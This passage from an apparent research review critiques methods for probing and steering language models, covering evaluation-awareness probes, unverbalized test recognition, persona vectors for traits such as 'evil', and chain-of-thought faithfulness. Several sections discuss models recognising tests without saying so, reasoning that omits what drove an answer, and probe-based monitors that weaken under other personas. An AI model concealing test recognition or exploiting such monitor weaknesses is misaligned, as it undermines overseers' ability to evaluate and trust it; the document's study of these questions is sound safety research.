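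Training on all four combinations of format and purpose reduced the 94.5% to 7.2%. Devbunova takes this as evidence that a probe can learn the purpose of a prompt when format no longer predicts it. But the conversational "test" prompts were opening lines from a collection of dialogues and contained nothing to indicate a test, so the new probe may have learned to recognise which collection a prompt came from.

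### Which published results survive

Chaudhary's team reported that scores rise with model size, and this trend remained after the one correction Noël could apply. Noël estimated how much of each score came merely from picking the best layer. This share was 30% for the typical model but hardly varied with size, so correcting for it lowered the correlation between score and size only from 0.600 to 0.561. The shuffled-label control would have been a stronger test, but it requires running all 15 models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters.

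Manek had also reported that the best layer for detecting a test moves from the end of the network towards the beginning as models get larger. Noël found that several layers often score almost equally well. Resampling the test prompts moved the best layer across 26% of the network in the typical model and 83% in the most extreme one. The shift may be real, but the position of a single best layer is too unstable to show it.

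Noël attributes the disagreement between the two studies to wording, but the difference in models is a likelier explanation. The 36 wordings show that wording could cause such a disagreement, but both studies describe a set of 203 contrastive questions from the same project, so they probably used the same wording. The only model families they share are Gemma and Llama, and they tested different generations of each. Chaudhary and colleagues also left Qwen out of their main analysis because its scores didn't follow the trend. They linked this to reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training. Differences in unreported details may also have contributed to the disagreement.

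The wordings are a designed set, not a sample of what researchers write. Noël points out that both published correlations fall within the range the 36 wordings produce, so the set's results aren't more extreme than those of current practice. But the share of variance due to wording depends on how varied the framings are, as it did for the deception instructions that Natarajan's team compared.

Averaging over many wordings also treats them as equally good, though some may resemble real tests more closely. A researcher with evidence of this would have reason to prefer those wordings. A reliable average can still measure the wrong thing. When Noël expressed each score relative to its shuffled baseline, reliability in seven models rose from 0.123 to 0.484. Yet two of the four Qwen2.5 models had average scores below the baseline, so the more reliable scores partly reflected how poorly the directions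 performed.

### When the model says it is being tested

A behavioural definition counts a model as aware if it says that it is being tested, so it needs no contrastive prompts. Heidari and colleagues compared this definition with a probe in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built the probe from 16 pairs of prompts, with openings such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In every model, the probe at its best layer could tell prompts in the honesty benchmark MASK apart from ordinary chat with an AUROC above 0.7. Random directions stayed near 0.5, but the team didn't pick the best layer for them. The MASK and chat prompts also differ in topic, style and length.

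To measure stated awareness, the team collected 3,000 replies to MASK prompts from each model. A judge model scored them from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model changes its answer because it thinks it is being tested). At least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0. The probe's scores barely predicted which replies scored higher, with a correlation below 0.19 at every layer of every model.

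That correlation looks weaker than it is, because stated awareness is so rare. If a share $p$ of replies states awareness and the probe picks them out with an AUROC of $A$, the rank correlation is approximately:

$$\rho \approx (A-0.5)\sqrt{12\,p\,(1-p)}$$

In Qwen3 32B, about 5% of replies scored above 0, so a perfect probe would have a correlation of only 0.39. The highest observed value, 0.188, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74. In Nemotron 49B, where 0.17% of replies scored above 0, a perfect probe would reach only 0.07. Random directions are a more informative comparison. The best one reached 0.134 in Qwen3 32B, and the probe did worse than the random baseline in four of the six models. These results provide little evidence that the probe detects whatever makes a model mention a test.

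Steering activations towards the "AI evaluator" side did raise the average judge score, by about 1.5 points in Qwen3 8B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. But the judge reads only the text, and a direction built from the words "AI evaluator" might make a model talk about evaluation without changing how it represents its situation.

The behavioural definition also depends on how the judge's instructions are worded. The team scored the replies again with a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 100. For the Olmo models that had been through further training, the share of replies with any sign of awareness rose from 3–6% to 57–67%. Most of the newly flagged replies only discussed the role or instructions the model had been given, such as a manager's order to blame a store closure on local safety. The researchers read 80 replies to which the two prompts gave very different scores,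 and only four mentioned a test. The original, stricter instructions were clearly better here, but a study that used only the looser ones would have reported widespread awareness.

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with twelve models, and AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing the best questions for each, lowered AUROC by up to 0.08. The identity of the model that wrote the real-use transcripts accounted for 11% of the variance in the answers.

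A model's answers to direct questions may not match a probe's results. In Manek's study, Llama 3.2 1B had the highest probe AUROC of the eleven models, 0.873, but was right only 51% of the time when asked to classify the same prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, by Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), compared six ways of measuring awareness and found that their results were barely correlated.

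Stated awareness can also fall while recognition rises. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute tests of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

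Donnelly's team trained a model to give a covert signal in its answers whenever it recognised a test, which provided a label for unstated recognition. They then tested whether probes built on the original model could predict the signal. Four directions from contrastive prompts, including the one Heidari's team used, had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56. The best of six probes trained on the original model's own statements about being tested reached 0.66. The signal mostly followed the format of exam-like questions and rarely appeared on safety tests, so this label covers only part of what researchers mean by evaluation awareness.

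## Character traits, tasks and reasoning habits: different directions with similar effects

Two directions with low cosine similarity can represent the same concept. Directions for several kinds of refusal steered models in similar ways, and two nearly perpendicular directions for deception both changed how often a model deceived. Studies of character traits, tasks and reasoning have found more cases like these, but also some in which different directions have different effects.

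### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as "evil" or "sycophantic". Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. It combines contrasting instructions with a check of what the model actually wrote. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, followed these steps:

1. Write five pairs of instructions, one asking for the trait and the other for its opposite.
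2. Combine each instruction with 20 questions, such as what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet, and let the model answer.
3. Have a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for the intended character and for coherence. Keep only the answers that score above 50 on both.
4. Average the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer, and take the difference in means between the two sets.

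This definition combines instructions with behaviour. The model writes its own text, and the judge removes the answers in which the model ignored the instruction. But in the remaining answers, the model was evil exactly when it was told to be, so the vector can contain traces of the instruction, as with probes for instructed lying.

Researchers also choose what to contrast a trait with. Moskvoretskii's instructions contrast sycophancy with intellectual honesty, and a researcher who contrasted it with rudeness would probably get a different vector. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) therefore describes both the high and the low end of each of its 53 traits. The filter varies too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which covers 240 traits, required a gap of at least 50 points between the scores of the two sides.

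### Three ways to make a model evil

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied OLMo 3 7B before its chat training, when it could only continue text, so they wrote about a character called Alex in three formats. The first describes Alex as malicious or kind and then starts a sentence about a situation. The second shows Alex's replies in short dialogues, and the third uses example stories.

The three "evil" vectors had pairwise cosines below 0.5. Replacing the judge model changed each vector much less, and the old and new versions had cosines of 0.93 to 0.99. The table shows how much each vector raised the average evil score, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without steering, the scores were between 1 and 2.

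| Vector from | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogues | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Stories | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

All these increases were statistically significant except the smallest. In separate controls, random directions and vectors from shuffled labels barely changed the scores, so the effects are real, even though the vectors that produced them are quite different. The format of the test mattered more than the choice of vector. The ranking of the vectors is also uncertain, because the dialogue vector went from weakest on average to strongest when a second judge did both the filtering and the scoring.

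Vectors with similar scores can produce different kinds of evil output. The team had another model sort the evil outputs by motive, using four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, wounded pride, idealism and sadism. The description vector produced more wounded pride than the others, while the dialogue vector produced more idealism and very little sadism. But in a second model, Apertus 8B, the dialogue vector produced more sadism than the others, so the same format can bring out different kinds of evil in different models.

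The vector for a given trait also changed direction during training. The earliest usable vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final one. Early vectors could still steer the finished chat model, though later ones usually worked better.

### The same trait in another persona

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* compares trait vectors extracted before and after a prompt gave the model another persona. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness changed with the persona. In this case, the less similar the vectors were, the more they differed in steering effects and in how well they worked as probes.

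Researchers usually extract such vectors from the default assistant, so a probe built this way may become less reliable when a user has prompted the model to adopt another persona, which is when a monitor is most needed. An assertive pirate and an assertive lawyer use different words, and a vector averaged over their replies would include that difference. The vector could therefore change with the persona even if the model has only one concept of assertiveness.

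In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. The resulting vector was more stable, tracking the model's preferences as they shifted across prompts and situations. This may be because "what the current character prefers" can have one direction even if a kind and a cruel character prefer opposite tasks. Similarly, labelling pieces "mine" and "yours" worked better than "black" and "white" for the Othello model.

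### How unlike directions can share an effect

In this invented example, activations have three axes, and a politeness score depends only on the first.

| Direction | Politeness | Sentence length | Enthusiasm | Cosine with A | Change in politeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.20 | 1 |
| C | 1 | −2 | 0 | −0.60 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 |

Directions A, B and C raise politeness equally, even though A and C are largely opposite. Direction D has the highest cosine similarity to A but has no effect on politeness. Both results are possible because cosine similarity depends on every axis, while the politeness score depends on only one.

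The general rule is short. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into a change in the output. If $Jv_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and adding $v_0$ to a steering vector makes no difference to the output.

But two directions can match on a score either because the part in which they differ has no effect on the output, as in the formula, or because it has effects that the score doesn't measure. In the example, A makes sentences longer and C makes them shorter. A researcher would notice this by reading the outputs, but not from the politeness scores alone.

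### Can steering identify a unique direction?

*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) uses this algebra to argue that steering results can't identify a single vector as the direction for a concept. If some directions have no effect on the output, infinitely many vectors will steer the model identically, and testing more outputs won't distinguish them.

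Venkatesh and Kurapath compared steering vectors from different extraction methods for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Vectors for the same trait from different methods had cosine similarities between −0.54 and +0.32. In eight of ten comparisons, the steered texts' trait scores differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations, which they treat as negligible.

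Two vectors that did nothing would also pass this test. The study's tables compare steered texts with each other, and only one plot of trait scores includes a steering strength of zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that the vectors reliably shift behaviour in the intended direction, but readers also need the size of that shift to interpret a difference between the vectors. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small if steering raises formality by two standard deviations, but if steering raises it by only 0.2, one of the vectors might have no effect.

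In their measurements, the vectors moved the model's next-token scores (logits) by a distance of 44 to 206 compared with no steering, depending on the trait and model. The vectors therefore changed the predictions, but this doesn't show that the change was towards the named trait.

The same measurements also show that the vectors were not strictly equivalent. Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random perpendicular vector of the same length to each steering vector. This moved the logits 85–105% as much as the original steering had in Qwen, and 54–84% as much in Llama, even where the trait scores hardly changed.

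They point out that swapping the steering vector for a random one moved the logits even further, but this follows from the geometry. The swap removes the steering vector's effect, of size $b$, and adds the random vector's effect, of size $p$. If the two effects are perpendicular, the total distance is $\sqrt{b^2+p^2}$, which is always more than $p$. For formality in Qwen, this gives $\sqrt{43.7^2+40.9^2} \approx 59.9$, close to the 57.8 they measured.

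The perturbed vector also still contains the whole original vector (their cosine is 0.71), so it is not surprising that it works. The comparison of extraction methods is the harder test.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86–94% of the activation space has no effect on the output, based on how few axes account for the variation in activations over 200 prompts. With one activation per prompt, the activations can vary along at most 199 axes, so most of a space with 2,048 or 4,096 axes would show no variation, whatever its effect on the output. An axis along which activations rarely vary may still affect the output if someone moves the activations along it. The algebra holds wherever ineffective directions exist, but the experiments mainly support the weaker conclusion that many vectors can't be told apart by their trait scores.

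### Four vectors for faithful reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, but the text can omit what determined the answer. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue that favoured a wrong option, such as an appeal to the opinion of a Stanford professor. They counted the reasoning as faithful if it mentioned the cue, and built vectors for this in four ways:

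- the difference in means between the model's own reasoning that mentioned the cue and its reasoning that didn't
- the same difference for synthetic texts, written from templates
- an optimized vector, which a program adjusted step by step until the steered model was likely to write text mentioning that cue
- a generic optimized vector, whose target text only resolves to consider the hints in the problem

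The table gives the cosines for the professor cue on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The last row shows how much the first vector changed the share of reasoning texts that mentioned the cue.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning and synthetic texts | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| The two optimized vectors | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Optimized and difference in means, largest size | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
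| Layer used | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| Change in mentions (percentage points) | +2 | +5 | +6 |

The four methods had similar effects, but the effects were weak on these questions. Even the 6-point increase for Gemma 3 12B has a margin of error of 9 points, so the true effect could be zero. The agreement is more convincing on MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, where all four vectors raised mentions in Gemma 3 12B by 24 to 28 points. The published cosines between methods are for GPQA, so the low similarity and the strong shared effect were measured on different sets of questions. The optimized vectors were nearly perpendicular to the others in all three models, so they probably are on MMLU too, but the study doesn't test this.

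A vector with a weak average effect can still change individual reasoning texts. On GPQA, the first vector made 22% of Gemma 3 12B's reasoning texts start mentioning the cue and 16% stop. On MMLU, the figures were 29% and 3%.

On MMLU, steering also seems to affect whether the reasoning mentions the cue, not just attention to the cue. The share of answers that followed the cue hardly changed (32% before steering and 35% after), but the share of those answers whose reasoning left out the cue fell from 31% to 5%.

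Nguyen and colleagues also used vectors from one set of questions on another. The effect depended mostly on the test questions, and a borrowed vector's effect correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the test set's own vector. Part of that correlation came from measuring both effects on the same questions, and it fell to 0.75 when they used separate halves. Successful transfer may therefore reflect how easily a model changes its behaviour in that setting more than where the vector came from.

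One layer-3 vector worked on MMLU although its cosine with the layer-10 MMLU vector was only 0.04. But the layers in between could turn one direction into the other. The difference in layers is also a reason not to conclude from the 0.80 that larger models have a more unified direction for faithfulness.

### The same task in two formats

A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, such as "hot → cold, big → small". *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested whether a model represents such a task the same way when the format changes. It presented seven tasks, including antonyms and translation, as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions.

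Function vectors and concept vectors both come from attention heads, the components of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the few heads that matter most for performance. To find these heads, the researchers inserted each head's average output from normal prompts into prompts with scrambled examples and measured how much this restored the right answer. A concept vector instead uses the heads whose outputs are most similar when the same task appears in different formats. In each of the four models, no head was in the top five for both kinds of vector.

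Function vectors for the same task were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Within either format, their average cosine in Llama 3.1 70B was 0.90, even though this average includes different tasks. These vectors aren't differences between two sets of examples, so their shared format hasn't been subtracted out. The cosine therefore mostly measures format, and subtracting each format's average might make the vectors for one task look more alike across formats.

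The format also affected steering. In one test, the prompt gave three examples of antonyms, two of English–French translation, and then the word "salty". Without steering, the model gave the French translation a higher probability than "sweet", which got 2%. The table shows which token's probability rose most when the team added an antonym vector, and by how many percentage points.

| Antonym vector from | Function vector | Concept vector |
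|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su", the start of a French antonym, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The nearly perpendicular function vectors have clearly different effects. The French one makes the model produce antonyms in French, and the multiple-choice one makes it start an answer such as "(a)". Recording only the probability of "sweet" would have made the French vector look like a failure, although it captured the right relation.

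Concept vectors are more consistent partly because the team chose their heads for stability across these formats. They also had smaller effects overall and did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples of the task. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found a similar split between prompts that describe a task in an instruction and prompts that demonstrate it with examples. The two kinds of prompt relied on different, partly overlapping heads, and using both function vectors together had additional benefits.

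### One label, three estimators

Unlike these comparisons, which all changed the examples or the target text, *How Language Models Choose Sides* kept both fixed and applied three estimators to the same activations. The paper gave Llama 3.1 8B conflicting instructions from the system prompt and the user, such as one to answer in JSON and the other in plain prose, and used a program to check which one the model had followed.

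| Estimator | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.81 |
| Difference in means, corrected for scatter within the classes | 0.97 |
| Logistic regression | 0.92 |

Changing only the estimator can make two directions almost perpendicular. Averaged over layers, the cosine between the plain and corrected difference-in-means directions had a magnitude of only 0.022, little more than expected by chance. The magnitude was 0.069 between the plain difference and logistic regression, and 0.296 between the corrected difference and logistic regression.

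A classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the instructions reached 0.80, and the plain difference in means was barely better. The plain difference may therefore mostly reflect which instructions were in the prompt, and this may explain some of the disagreement.

In this study, the best detector, the corrected difference, steered poorly, and the team didn't steer with the plain difference. An average of the logistic-regression directions for four of the conflicts steered best. At the same strength, the directions for single conflicts gave 11–26% compliance with the system prompt and their average gave 39.5%, compared with 13.2% without steering. This is consistent with a shared component, because averaging keeps what the four directions have in common and shrinks the rest.

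Similar directions can also have different effects. A logistic-regression direction trained on all four conflicts together was close in cosine similarity to the average of the four directions, but it steered much less effectively.

The team counted only coherent replies. In one setting, checking only for the required format gave a compliance rate of 27.6%, even though 98.3% of the model's replies were repetitive loops.

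### Cosine, transfer and steering as evidence

A low cosine similarity shows that two procedures produced different vectors. It is evidence about the definitions only if the procedures use the same estimator and layer, and split-half agreement within each is much higher than the similarity between them. Even then, the vectors may differ only in parts that are irrelevant to the concept.

If a probe trained on examples from one definition of a concept also works on examples from another, the two sets must share a feature that separates positive from negative examples. That feature could be the concept itself or something incidental, such as format. Even when a steering vector produces the intended behaviour in a new setting, vectors from quite different sources may do so equally well.

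If steering with a vector does better than both no steering and random vectors of the same length, some component of the vector influences the measured behaviour. Equal effects are weak evidence that two vectors represent the same thing, because the researcher may have measured too little. Different effects at matched strengths are more informative, since they show that the vectors aren't interchangeable. A researcher who suspects that two vectors represent the same thing should therefore look for differences in their effects, such as in the motives behind an evil reply or the language of an antonym.
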